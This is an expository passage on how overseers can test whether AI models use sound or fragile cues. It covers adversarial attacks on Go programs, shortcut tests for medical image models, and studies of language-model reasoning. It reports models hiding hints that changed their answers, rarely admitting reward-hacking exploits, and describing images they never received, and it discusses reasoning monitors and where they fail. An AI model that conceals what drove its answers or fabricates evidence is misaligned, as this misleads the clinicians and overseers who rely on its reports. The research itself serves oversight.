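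The grandmasters were learning to find AlphaZero's moves, which is a reasonable measure of improvement in chess because the program plays much better than they do. A diagnostic model can't be assumed to be better than radiologists, so those who learned its cue would have to get better at predicting something independent of the model, such as a biopsy result or a patient's own report of pain. The cases would also have to resemble the ones they see in practice.

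This test isn't possible yet for the knee-pain network, because nobody has identified the features it uses. A failed test would also be hard to interpret. People might be unable to learn a cue because it is an artefact, or because it is spread over thousands of pixels that human vision can't combine.

### Strong play from a fragile rule

A program's unfamiliar cues may not deserve trust even when it is much better than people, though AlphaZero's results might suggest that they do. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes programs trained solely to beat KataGo, one of the strongest programs for the board game Go. They did not play Go well, but they won more than 97 per cent of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings by luring it into serious blunders.

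People can learn a program's weaknesses as well as its strengths, as attacks on superhuman Go programs show. In Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The best-known attack, called the cyclic attack, gets the program to form a ring of connected stones, which the attacker then surrounds. The program treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could learn it well enough to beat the programs consistently without a computer's help.

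KataGo's usual way of judging such positions must work in nearly all ordinary games, or the program would not have become so strong. Good players seldom create the positions where this method fails, so millions more ordinary games might never have exposed the fault. Testing the program's average strength, or teaching people the concepts behind its good moves, could easily have missed the fault too.

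The fault was hard to fix even after researchers knew about it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tried three defences: training on positions people had constructed to show the attack, training repeatedly against new attackers, and changing the design of the network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood attackers newly trained against the improved program. Most of the new attacks that worked reliably were variants of the cyclic attack, so the programs had learned to recognise particular examples without learning the general danger.

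## Which tests separate a sound cue from a fragile one?

KataGo's fault stayed hidden because ordinary games rarely tested it. An overseer who suspects a cue must therefore find or create cases where a sound cue and a fragile one lead to different answers. The quickest tests need only the model and some altered inputs. Others need data from several hospitals or the means to retrain the model.

### Change the cue alone

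In an invariance test, the tester changes only the cue. If the cue shouldn't matter, a changed answer counts against the model. If the answers stay the same across many cases, the model probably isn't using the cue. When the correct answer depends on the cue, as it often does with the word "not", the tester also has to work out the new correct answer.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this test on models that answer multiple-choice questions about medical images. They took 306 questions in which the correct option was longer or more specific than the others, and had a language model reword the options to remove the difference. Accuracy fell by 6.6 percentage points. Since the rewording might have made the questions harder, they also checked which wrong options the models chose. The models picked the reworded wrong options 9.5 points more often and the unchanged ones 2.9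 points less often, as would be expected if they had been relying on length. But the rewording may also have made the reworded options more plausible, so length might not explain the whole shift.

Images are harder to edit cleanly. *Spatially Gated Diffusion for Localized Counterfactual Chest Radiograph Editing* (2026) warns that an edit can follow the instruction and still alter another finding or move a medical device. In an example from *An Interpretable Local Editing Model for Counterfactual Medical Image Generation* (2026), several existing editing tools added signs of fluid in the lungs to a chest X-ray but also changed the patient's apparent age and race. If a diagnosis changes after such an edit, the tester can't tell which alteration was responsible.

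An edited X-ray can look realistic even if the edit changed more than intended. Cooke and colleagues edited 800 X-rays, and two readers judged about 93 per cent of them realistic. But the readers saw no real X-rays for comparison, and a model may respond to changes too subtle for a person to see. One safeguard is to also make an irrelevant change of the same size, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches as well as side markers.

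For models that take both images and text, a tester can change each in turn to find out which decided the answer. *Which Modality Decides?* (2026) tried this on models with planted shortcuts. The method flagged every case where the model followed a shortcut in the image and 73.8 per cent of those where it followed one in the text, with no false alarms. A looser threshold caught 81.0 per cent of the text cases but also flagged 4 to 7 per cent of the sound ones.

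### Make the cue conflict with the other evidence

A model that uses a cue may still give more weight to better evidence. Testers can check this with cases in which the cue points to one answer and all the other evidence points to another. A model that follows the cue in these cases is relying on it too much.

In *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) varied how many training pictures showed a bird on the "wrong" background, then tested the network on the same birds pasted onto both land and water.

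| Training pictures with the wrong background | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 98% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 94% | 22% |

The percentages show the share of birds the network classified correctly. As pictures of birds on the wrong background became rarer in training, the network did worse on such pictures and no worse on the others. Even in the last row, though, it got some of the wrong-background pictures right, which a network using the background alone could not have done.

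The same researchers tested a cue that nobody had planted. In a public collection of skin pictures, coloured calibration patches appear beside nearly half of the benign marks and none of the malignant ones. A network trained on the collection recognised 57 per cent of malignant marks without a patch and 37 per cent of those with a patch pasted in, so the patch accounts for about 20 points. The network missed 43 per cent even without a patch, so judging by the 37 per cent alone could overstate the patch's effect.

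The best-known conflict test comes from Geirhos and colleagues, who made images that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. Networks tended to name the texture, while people tended to name the shape, and many researchers concluded that image networks are biased towards texture. The usual score is the share of shape answers among all shape and texture answers.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) object in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that this ratio hides how well a model recognises either cue. A model that names the shape in 8 per cent of pictures and the texture in 2 per cent gets the same score as one that names them in 80 and 20 per cent. Many of the pictures are also hard to interpret. In one, a keyboard with an elephant's texture no longer looks like a keyboard. People also agreed poorly about which textures they were seeing (0.29, where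 1 is perfect agreement).

The list of permitted answers also affects the result. When standard networks could choose any of their usual labels, they named the shape in 4 per cent of the pictures and the texture in 21 per cent. When they had to choose from the test's own categories, the figures were 20 and 30 per cent. Shape therefore made up 16 per cent of the shape and texture answers with the usual labels, and 40 per cent with the test's categories. Kim and colleagues' replacement test uses separate pictures for shape and texture, which people find easier to recognise, and scores each cue on its own.

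Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argue that a model may follow the more conspicuous of two cues when they conflict but rely on the other for ordinary pictures. They weakened one kind of cue at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. A standard network kept 80 per cent of its accuracy when they smoothed the texture, but only 28 per cent when they cut the pictures into a six-by-six grid and shuffled the pieces. People kept 76 per cent on the shuffled pictures, and the same kind of network kept 62 per cent when trained with a more modern procedure.

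They conclude that such networks rely mainly on local shape. But by their own measurements, smoothing left about half of the texture, while shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape. Shuffling also creates pictures unlike any the network has seen. The experiment gives good reason to doubt the texture claim, but the gap between 80 and 28 per cent is partly due to how much of each cue they removed.

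### Remove the cue, or leave only the cue

A model that does just as well without a cue doesn't need that cue. If the model does well when given only the cue, the cue is enough to produce its answers. A model that still finds a disease after someone covers the diseased organ is probably using something other than the organ.

In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) masked parts of chest X-rays and photographs of the back of the eye. A network trained on whole X-rays detected pleural effusion with an AUC of 0.86 when they blacked out the lungs, but only 0.47 when they kept only the lungs. These scores don't prove that the network relied on a spurious cue, because an effusion is fluid around the lungs, and a mask that follows the lungs' outline may remove the wrong part of the picture. When they kept a whole rectangle around the lungs, the AUC was 0.91.

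Their results for pneumonia are harder to explain away, because pneumonia is a disease of the lung itself. Networks trained and tested with the whole rectangle blacked out still reached at least 0.74, so something outside the lungs must have predicted the label. But these networks had to use whatever remained in the images, so their success doesn't show that a network trained on unmasked images uses the same cues.

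The eye photographs gave a different result. Doctors diagnose glaucoma largely from the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye. Networks trained and tested without the disc scored 0.58, or 0.44 when the researchers blacked out a rectangle around it, little or no better than guessing. An earlier study by Hemelings and colleagues reported good results without the disc, so the outcome seems to depend on the dataset.

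A mask can also become a cue. When Sourget and colleagues enlarged the visible area around the disc only in glaucoma pictures, a network trained on discs alone separated those pictures from the others perfectly. The network was responding to the size of the visible area, and disc size is not in itself a sign of glaucoma.

For multiple-choice questions, testers can withhold the image. The models in the study by Wang and colleagues got 62.6 per cent right with the complete question, 54.0 per cent without the image and 29.7 per cent with only the answer options, so most of their success didn't require the image. A doctor can also answer some questions from the patient's history, so this isn't always a fault, but it makes the score poor evidence that the model can read scans.

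Sometimes a tester can find natural cases without the cue. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering Shortcut Learning in Audio Classifiers*, trained a classifier on recordings in which the sound of liquid always came with a woman speaking. The share of clips it classified correctly, averaged over the target clips and the other clips, was 0.85 with speech and 0.58 without. The two tests used different recordings of liquid, but a second classifier, trained without the speech, scored 0.83 on both, which suggests that neither set was harder.

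That comparison matters more for birds and wind. The classifier trained on windy recordings fell from 0.89 to 0.71 when the wind was absent, but the one trained without wind also scored higher on the windy set (0.85) than on the set without wind (0.76). Nearly half of the drop could therefore come from the recordings themselves. A classifier trained on dogs with clocks in the background showed no drop.

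A developer who can retrain the model can run a more controlled version of the test, which Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025) describe in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*. They train one network on clean pictures and an identical one on pictures with a planted cue, then count the extra errors the second makes on clean test pictures. They found that no single block of layers accounted for the shortcut, so a developer probably couldn't remove it by replacing one part of the network.

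### Measure the cue at new sites and times

The tests so far show whether the model uses the cue. Testing whether the cue stays reliable means measuring how often it is right in other places and in later years.

In an invented example, four hospitals each check a pneumonia model on 200 chest X-rays, half of them from patients with pneumonia. One possible cue is a label that one scanner prints, and the home hospital uses that scanner for most of its pneumonia patients. Another is heart monitor wires, which nurses attach mainly to frail patients. A cue counts as right when it appears on the X-ray of a patient with pneumonia or is absent from the X-ray of a patient without it.

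| Cue | Home hospital | Hospital B | Hospital C | Hospital D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner label | 82% | 55% | 48% | 60% |
| Monitor wires | 82% | 81% | 83% | 80% |

The scanner label and the wires predict pneumonia equally well at the home hospital. At the other hospitals, the label does little better than chance, so it is clearly fragile. The wires predict pneumonia at all four hospitals because each has frail patients, who are more likely both to have a monitor and to catch pneumonia. An overseer might mistake the wires for a sound cue from these results, but can discover the role of frailty by separating the home hospital's patients by how frail they are.

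| Patients | Pneumonia among those with wires | Pneumonia among those without |
|---|---|---|
| Frail | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) |
| Not frail | 1 of 10 (10%) | 9 of 90 (10%) |

Once we know whether a patient is frail, the wires give no further evidence of pneumonia. A doctor who can see the patient already knows whether they are frail. The cue would also fail at a hospital that monitored everybody, because it would point to pneumonia in all 200 cases and be right in 100. Adding more hospitals that monitor only frail patients would never reveal this failure.

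Changes over time can have the same effect as a change of hospital. If the home hospital replaces its scanner, the label may stop working there too. A developer can check for this by training the model on earlier X-rays and testing it on the latest year's.

The overseer should check how often the cue gives the right answer, as well as how often the model does, because a model can do worse at a new hospital for reasons unrelated to the cue. When Sourget and colleagues tested their networks on X-rays from another collection, the one trained on whole images scored 0.72 for effusion. The one trained only on lungs scored 0.53, even though it could not have learned a cue outside the lungs. The test used whole X-rays, which were unfamiliar to the lungs-only network, and this may explain part of its poor score.

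### Trace how the cue entered the data

The monitor wire example resembles a real case. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes a model that sorted chest X-rays into normal and abnormal. One of the main concepts it used was "wiring", which responded to pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads. These devices show that a doctor already suspected the patient was ill.

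To trace a cue, the overseer asks who or what put it in the image, whether that happened before or after the diagnosis, and whether the cue will be there when people use the model. It is a good sign if the cue comes from the disease itself, but a bad sign if it comes from an earlier diagnosis that the model is supposed to make.

Tracing can also show whether more training data of the same kind would help. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, point out that a doctor who marks a mole with ink may know things that the picture doesn't show. If so, the most accurate possible model would use the ink, no matter how many such pictures it was trained on. A picture of a bird usually contains enough information to identify the species, so a model could ignore the background without losing accuracy, but ordinary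 training may not lead it to do so.

An object that is a shortcut in one question can be relevant evidence in another. Wang and colleagues note that a question may ask about a chest tube itself, and that an arrow may mark the part of the scan to examine. An overseer who treated every tube and arrow as a forbidden cue would reject some correct reasoning.

### Shortcut testing

Age is harder to judge than a scanner label because it is a real cause of many diseases. A model that predicts higher risk for older patients may be right, but it may also give age too much weight and miss disease in younger patients.

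In *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) count a model's use of age as a shortcut only if it makes the model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. Their test compares many versions of a model whose internal values contain different amounts of information about age.

1. They give the network two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. Both use the same internal values.
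2. They vary how strongly the age output affects training. A positive setting encourages the network to encode age, and a negative one pushes it to discard age. With 25 settings and five random starting points for each, this produces 125 models.
3. They freeze each model and train a simple predictor to estimate age from its internal values. A small error means that the model encodes a lot about age.
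4. They measure unfairness by how much the model's detection rate and false-alarm rate change with age. A score of 0 means no steady change, and 0.02 means a change of roughly 22 per cent per decade.
5. They discard models with an AUC below 0.8, then calculate whether the remaining models become less fair as they encode more about age.

They tried this on X-rays with and without pleural effusion. A network trained only to predict age was off by 6.4 years on average, compared with 13.6 years for guessing the average age, so the range of age encoding was wide enough for the test to work. They then removed some patients from the training data to widen or close the age gap between patients with and without the disease.

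| Training data | Average age gap | Average AUC | Correlation between age error and unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | 0.882 | −0.22 |
| Gap widened | 11.2 years | 0.901 | −0.67 |
| Gap roughly closed | Close to 0 | 0.883 | 0.12 (not significant) |

Models that were worse at encoding age were fairer, and this negative correlation indicates a shortcut. The shortcut was weak in the original data but strong when the researchers widened the gap. Widening the gap also raised the AUC, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred the least fair models.

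How much a model encoded about age was by itself a poor guide to its disparity. Among models that encoded age about equally well, with age errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years, the average disparity was 1.6 per cent per decade for those trained on the balanced data and 47 per cent for those trained on the data with the widened gap. In the balanced data, age didn't help predict the disease.

In a separate test on enlarged hearts, models that encoded more about patients' race were less fair, and some fairer models were just as accurate. In the acne test, people with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than those with other skin conditions. The model encoded age strongly and was much worse at finding acne in older people, but its unfairness didn't change significantly with how strongly it encoded age. Brown and colleagues concluded that a shortcut probably wasn't the main cause of the unfairness.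 Acne might look different in older people, for example, or the training data might contain too few of them.

The acne result is borderline. Its correlation was −0.18 (p = 0.07), close to the −0.22 (p = 0.02) that counted as a shortcut in the original effusion data. The test didn't detect a shortcut, but one may still exist. The test also can't measure how large a shortcut is, and it needs patients' demographic details and a developer willing to train many models.

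An overseer who has only a finished model could use a newer test from Sharma's *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026). The test removes whatever information about age and sex a simple classifier can read from the model's internal values, then measures how much worse the disease predictions become. If they get worse, the model may be using age as a shortcut, or the disease may change the body in the same way ageing does. For example, glaucoma and ageing both alter the optic disc.

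Sharma separates these by pairing each patient who has the disease with a healthy one of the same sex and nearly the same age, then repeating the removal. Age and sex no longer predict the disease in these pairs, so a drop caused by a shortcut should disappear, while one caused by shared biology should remain. Before matching, the removal worsened predictions in all 12 combinations of model, dataset and disease. After matching, no drop was large enough for the test to detect reliably. Matching on age alone left a consistent drop in four combinations, which disappeared when Sharma also matched on sex. One small eye dataset had too few patients to match on sex.

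Sharma concludes that all 12 drops are best explained as shortcuts, but that may be too strong because the test is not very sensitive to shared biology. When Sharma artificially made diseased eyes resemble older ones, the drop before matching grew from 0.022 to 0.125 in AUC, but the matched test registered only 0.007. The smallest effect the matched test can reliably detect is about 0.005, so it could miss a fair amount of real overlap.

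Such tests are worth repeating whenever a developer adjusts a model. Sharma trained an eye model further on a small dataset in which the healthy people were younger than the patients. The model's AUC for glaucoma barely changed, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and age in healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to between 0.47 and 0.50.

### Why no set of tests is complete

Two models can do equally well on the same test and still work differently. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in the random numbers used in training. Accuracy averaged 75.9 per cent on ordinary test pictures, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, and 19.7 per cent on heavily pixelated ones, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on ordinary pictures did not reliably predict how well it would do on pixelated ones, and its accuracy on one kind of damaged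 picture did little to predict its accuracy on another.

They also tested ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease. The copies' scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two copies gave similarly reliable probabilities for every familiar camera, but their reliability differed on the new one. An overseer therefore shouldn't approve one copy based on tests of another, even if the developer used the same data and program for both. Nobody can test every camera, so two copies that agree on all the tests so far may still disagree on the next camera.

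*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) describes how to look for such differences without a new dataset by comparing the explanations that equally accurate models give for the same cases. If the explanations point to different cues, accuracy alone can't have determined which cue each model uses. Models whose explanations agree may still share a bad cue.

Two tests for the same cue can also give conflicting results. Joshi and colleagues gave BERT the same two word-overlap tests as RoBERTa, using sentence pairs in which the second repeats the first one's words but doesn't follow from it.

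| Model | Correct on HANS | Correct on similar pairs from the usual collection |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 12.9% | 82.5% |
| RoBERTa | 56.2% | 93.6% |

RoBERTa appears to have a serious problem with word overlap when tested on HANS, but only a minor one when tested on the other pairs. HANS may exaggerate the problem because its grammar is unfamiliar, while the other pairs may be too easy because they come from the same collection as the training data. RoBERTa does better than BERT on both sets, so that ranking is more reliable than either estimate of how much the models rely on overlap.

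Running many tests at once helps only if the tests are reliable. *SHORTKIT-ML* combines more than 20 methods for finding shortcuts in a model's internal values. On artificial data with no shortcut, three of the methods reported one every time. Requiring at least seven of 12 methods to agree removed the false alarms, but that rule would have missed a weak shortcut planted in the data, which only five methods detected. Four of the 12 never detected anything because they needed information that the artificial data didn't contain.

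Planting a cue in the training data is still one of the better ways to check a test before trusting it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) trained ten skin-cancer models on pictures that contained an artificial microscope artefact in varying proportions. The method's estimate of the artefact's importance rose with the share of each model's accuracy that depended on it, and stayed near zero for cues that a model hadn't learned. A test that fails this check isn't worth running, but even one that passes may still miss natural cues, which can be fainter than a planted artefact or mixed up with real signs of disease.

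## Does a language model's written reasoning show which cue it used?

Researchers also plant cues to check whether language models' chains of thought show which cues they used. An overseer can read this reasoning without editing an image or retraining a model, but the reasoning can be medically sound even if it didn't produce the answer.

Suppose a model reads about a patient with a fever, a cough and crackling sounds in one lung, followed by a note that a senior doctor suspects pneumonia. It answers "pneumonia" and cites the fever, cough and crackles. A doctor can confirm that these are good reasons, but can't tell by reading them whether the model would have given the same answer without the note. To find out, someone has to delete the note and ask the model again. Unlike the neonatal nurses, who at first could not describe their cues at all, a model nearly always produces a fluent account.

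A correct answer doesn't guarantee correct reasoning either. In *Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning*, Jiang, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate the reasoning of a stronger one. Its accuracy on American medical licensing questions, measured by its most common answer from 64 attempts, rose from 74.7 to 84.1 per cent. But another AI model judged 50.3 per cent of its reasoning steps factually wrong, up from 30.6 per cent before the training. Two clinical experts who checked 450 steps found a smaller increase, of about 13 percentage points. Even on questions that the model got right both before and after the training, the share of faulty steps rose from 22.1 to 37.5 per cent. The study tested whether the steps were true, but not whether the answers depended on them.

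### Planting a hint

To test whether reasoning reveals a cue, researchers can add a hint to a multiple-choice question:

1. They ask the question without the hint and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. They keep only the cases where the answer changes to the hinted option.
4. They count how often the reasoning in those cases acknowledges the hint.

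*Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), a study by Anthropic, measured how often a model's written reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed its answer. The rate was 25 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me*, which summarises the study, reports that reasoning which omitted the hint tended to be longer than reasoning which acknowledged it. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward, their reasoning acknowledged the exploit less than 2 per cent of the time.

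*Lie to Me* also reports a larger test of the same kind, on 12 models that anyone can download. The hints changed 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of those cases, ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent across models. The rate was 79.4 per cent for hints presented as coming from a stolen answer key, 53.9 per cent for a professor's opinion and 35.5 per cent for a claim that the model had chosen the same option in an earlier conversation.

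These rates depend heavily on the method. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged the hints 74.8 per cent of the time in this test, nearly twice its rate in Anthropic's, perhaps because the hints were more explicit or the criteria for acknowledging them were looser. Classifying the same reasoning differently raised one model's rate from 68.3 to 98.9 per cent. Some answers may also have changed for reasons other than the hint, since any rewording can change a close decision, and the reasoning would then have had no influence from the hint to acknowledge. The tests are good evidence that models often leave out a cue that changed their answer, but they don't reliably measure how often.

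Whether an overseer sees the hint mentioned also depends on whether they read the reasoning or only the final response. In a rough keyword count, the hint was mentioned in about 87.5 per cent of reasoning traces but only 28.6 per cent of final responses. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero.

### Diagnosing from a missing picture

In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested six models on questions from two medical journals, with and without the images. Without them, the accuracy of GPT-5, OpenAI's main model in 2025, fell only from 86.6 to 82.9 per cent on the JAMA questions, but from 80.9 to 67.6 per cent on those from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM).

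Many of the questions describe the patient in enough detail to suggest an answer, so the researchers selected 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would get 20 per cent right. The researchers then altered the options. These are GPT-5's results.

| Change to the options | Correct with the image | Correct without the image |
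|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 37.7% |
| New order | 70.9% | 32.0% |
| One wrong option replaced by "Unknown" | 71.7% | 42.9% |
| All four wrong options replaced by unrelated ones | 90.9% | 20.0% |

In the last row, unrelated options replaced the original wrong ones, and without the image the model did no better than guessing. The original wrong options must therefore have helped it find the right one. Question writers tend to choose wrong answers that resemble the right one, which can give it away. The model's training data might also have included some of the questions from the internet. With the image, the unrelated options made the task much easier because they plainly didn't fit the picture.

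Without the images, GPT-5 chose the right diagnosis more often when "Unknown" was one of the options, even though "Unknown" would have been a sensible answer. It seems to have treated "Unknown" as one more option to rule out. GPT-4o, an older model, had the lowest score of the group without the images, 3.4 per cent, because it usually declined to answer. Declining was probably the safest behaviour in the group.

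The models' explanations did not reliably reveal any of this. Gu and colleagues read a selection and found models justifying correct answers with features that were not in the image, and sometimes with features of an image the model had never received.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, use the term mirage reasoning for when a model describes an image it was never given. They asked models 200 questions about images without supplying the images or mentioning that they were missing. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described visual details more than 60 per cent of the time on average. The researchers saw no noticeable difference between these descriptions and those the models wrote about real images.

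They also tested four models on six standard sets of questions about images and videos. Without the visual input, the models kept 70 to 80 per cent of their usual accuracy on average. For example, a model that scored 60 per cent with the images and 45 per cent without them would have kept 75 per cent. Guessing accounts for part of this, since one set consisted of yes/no questions about radiology, which random guessing would get right half the time.

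In one experiment, they trained a small text-only model on more than 570,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays from ReXVQA, the largest public collection of its kind, with the images removed. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models in the comparison and outscored radiologists by more than 10 per cent on average. It also wrote explanations that described the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

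The result shows that a program can describe an X-ray convincingly, and name the right finding, from the wording of the question. A model's description of a shadow on the lung is therefore weak evidence that it used the shadow. The comparison was unfair to radiologists, who don't prepare by studying half a million questions from the same source, and the result doesn't prove that the larger models answered in the same way as the program.

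Asadi and colleagues propose deleting from each collection every question that any of the compared models can answer without the image. This removed about three quarters of the questions in three collections. On the remaining microscopy questions, GPT-5.1's accuracy with the images was 15.4 per cent, down from 61.5 per cent on the full set and below the 20 per cent expected from guessing among five options. The filter removes questions whose text suggests the right answer but keeps those whose text suggests a wrong one, so it understates how well the models read images. The researchers warn against treating the new scores as absolute measures.

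They also found that GPT-5.1 usually did worse when they told it the image was missing and asked it to guess. A tester who wants to know how much a model can do without an image should therefore remove the image without saying so.

### Changing one fact about the patient

Text-only medical questions allow a finer test. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) changed single facts in these questions. They swapped the patient's age or sex, turned "reports fever" into "does not report fever", or replaced "acute" with "chronic". They then checked whether the reasoning mentioned the new fact and whether the answer changed. They audited 14 models but had the reasoning of only 11. The averages for those 11 were as follows.

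| | Answer stayed the same | Answer changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning mentioned the new fact | 7.6% | 2.9% |
| Reasoning did not mention it | 72.9% | 16.6% |

The 72.9 per cent figure makes the problem look worse than it is. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5 per cent, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A doctor might also notice that a patient is 70 instead of 40, decide it makes no difference, and not mention it. The fault is clearer when the reasoning contradicts the question. When asked which drug prevents chronic mountain sickness, one model wrote about acute mountain sickness and gave the same answer as before.

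The 16.6 per cent is more worrying for an overseer who relies on written reasoning, because in these cases the answer changed after the edit but the reasoning never mentioned the edited fact. Some of these changes may just reflect unstable answers, but others could be dangerous. The clinicians separately reviewed 75 edited questions where the answer had changed, and both judged the change harmful in 10. In one, after the researchers changed the patient's age or sex, a model stopped treating symptoms as urgent even though they resembled sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

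Xu and colleagues also deleted steps from the reasoning, altered its words or cut it short, and then had the model finish. For 11 of the 14 models, average accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. The models still had the question and might have solved it again from scratch, so this shows only that they didn't need that particular text. But nine of the models also did about as well, at the median, when asked for an answer without any reasoning.

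The researchers call such reasoning "decorative", meaning it doesn't determine the answer. This is a milder criticism than calling it false, because decorative reasoning may still give a reader good grounds for accepting the answer. Most of the 11 models were small and fairly old. One model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning ignored the edits in both its reasoning and its answer only 51 per cent of the time, but mainly because its answers changed more often without explanation.

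### An opinion or some evidence?

Some hints in these tests name an answer, as a professor's opinion does, while others give a reason for one, as a false test result does. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared the two kinds on 8,627 medical questions. To each question they added either a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option or a bare assertion that the same option was correct. For 1,153 of the questions, they then checked whether the final response mentioned the added text.

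| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

All three models followed the assertion more often than the fabricated evidence and mentioned it less often. Responses that didn't mention the assertion had usually adopted the wrong option (61 to 88 per cent), whereas those that didn't mention the fabricated evidence rarely had (2 to 15 per cent).

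Following someone else's opinion can be part of expertise. A junior doctor has good reason to take a specialist's diagnosis seriously, and GPT-5.4 distinguished between sources. An assertion attributed to an authority raised its rate of choosing the wrong option by 71 percentage points, and one attributed to the patient raised it by 4. But an assertion with no particular source still raised it by 53 points, whereas an expert would want to know who had made the claim and on what grounds. Like the London magistrates who followed the prosecution, a model that repeats an opinion adds nothing to it, but it appears to be giving a second opinion when it builds a rationale from the patient's symptoms.

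A cue can influence a model's reasoning without being mentioned in it. The researchers took 40 chains of thought in which R1-14B had adopted the wrong option without mentioning the added sentence. They cut each one off at various points, attached the part before the cut to the question without the added sentence, and had the model continue. When the added sentence had been fabricated evidence, about the first third of the reasoning was enough to make the wrong answer likely. When it had been a bare assertion, about 70 per cent was needed. Fabricated evidence may therefore affect the reasoning from early on, and a bare assertion nearer the conclusion. However, the researchers had no ordinary reasoning for comparison, and models may settle on an answer late anyway.

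### Exam skill and medical skill

A tester who knows which cue a model used still has to judge whether a doctor should use it. Ruling out options by their wording is a useful exam skill that improves students' marks. Models can do it too. In *ReMedQA*, Cocchieri, Ragazzi and colleagues (2026) hid the questions and showed models only the four options, and some models picked the right one more than half the time, where guessing would give 25 per cent. But a doctor seeing a patient has no examiner-written options to compare, so can't use this cue.

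Cocchieri and colleagues ask each question in seven forms, including one with no answer options, and count it as correct only if the model gets all seven right. This standard is strict, but it removes most of the credit a model could get from exam technique.

A strong expectation based on the patient's age and symptoms is different, because doctors have that information too. The expectation becomes a fault if the patient's scan can't change it.

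Suppose that 80 of 100 patients with a certain history have pneumonia, and that X-rays look abnormal in 90 per cent of people with pneumonia and 10 per cent of those without it. Then 8 of the 80 patients with pneumonia will have a clear X-ray, as will 18 of the 20 without it. Only 8 of the 26 patients with clear X-rays, or 31 per cent, have pneumonia, so a doctor who expected pneumonia should think it unlikely after seeing a clear X-ray. A model that relied on the history alone would diagnose pneumonia every time and be right for 80 patients. One that also used the X-ray would be right for 90. Both models could write that the X-ray showed a shadow on the lung, which would be true for most patients.

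Swapping the image can distinguish these two models. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a different option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 per cent. It still followed the new image in about half of the questions, which a model that relied only on the text could not have done. The researchers acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to read, so the drop may overstate how strongly the model stuck to its expectations.

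### When the reasoning is worth reading

Written reasoning is more reliable when the model needs it to reach the answer, as when it works out a drug dose in steps that build on one another. An overseer can then read the steps to see which figures it used. Linzmayer and Elhadad cite a 2025 study by Emmons and colleagues, in which a second model monitored the first one's output for signs of trouble. Monitoring worked well when the first model could not misbehave without writing out its reasoning. A model seldom needs written reasoning to answer a short multiple-choice question, so the medical studies may understate how reliable the reasoning is on longer tasks.

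Even on those short questions, the reasoning helped somewhat. Linzmayer and Elhadad used a small model as a monitor to estimate how likely it was that something other than the clinical evidence had steered each answer. They set the threshold so that it raised false alarms on 5 per cent of clean cases. The monitor caught 46 per cent of the corrupted answers from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning, or 78 per cent once the researchers had given it a description of what to look for. It never caught more than 32 per cent from final responses alone. The 78 per cent is probably an overestimate, because the researchers wrote the description after studying the same cases. The monitor also did worse when the reasoning never mentioned the cue.

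An overseer can therefore use written reasoning to find cues worth testing, but many overseers can't read it. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May 2026 OpenAI gave customers only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models left the reasoning out by default. A summary may omit the remark that would have revealed the cue.

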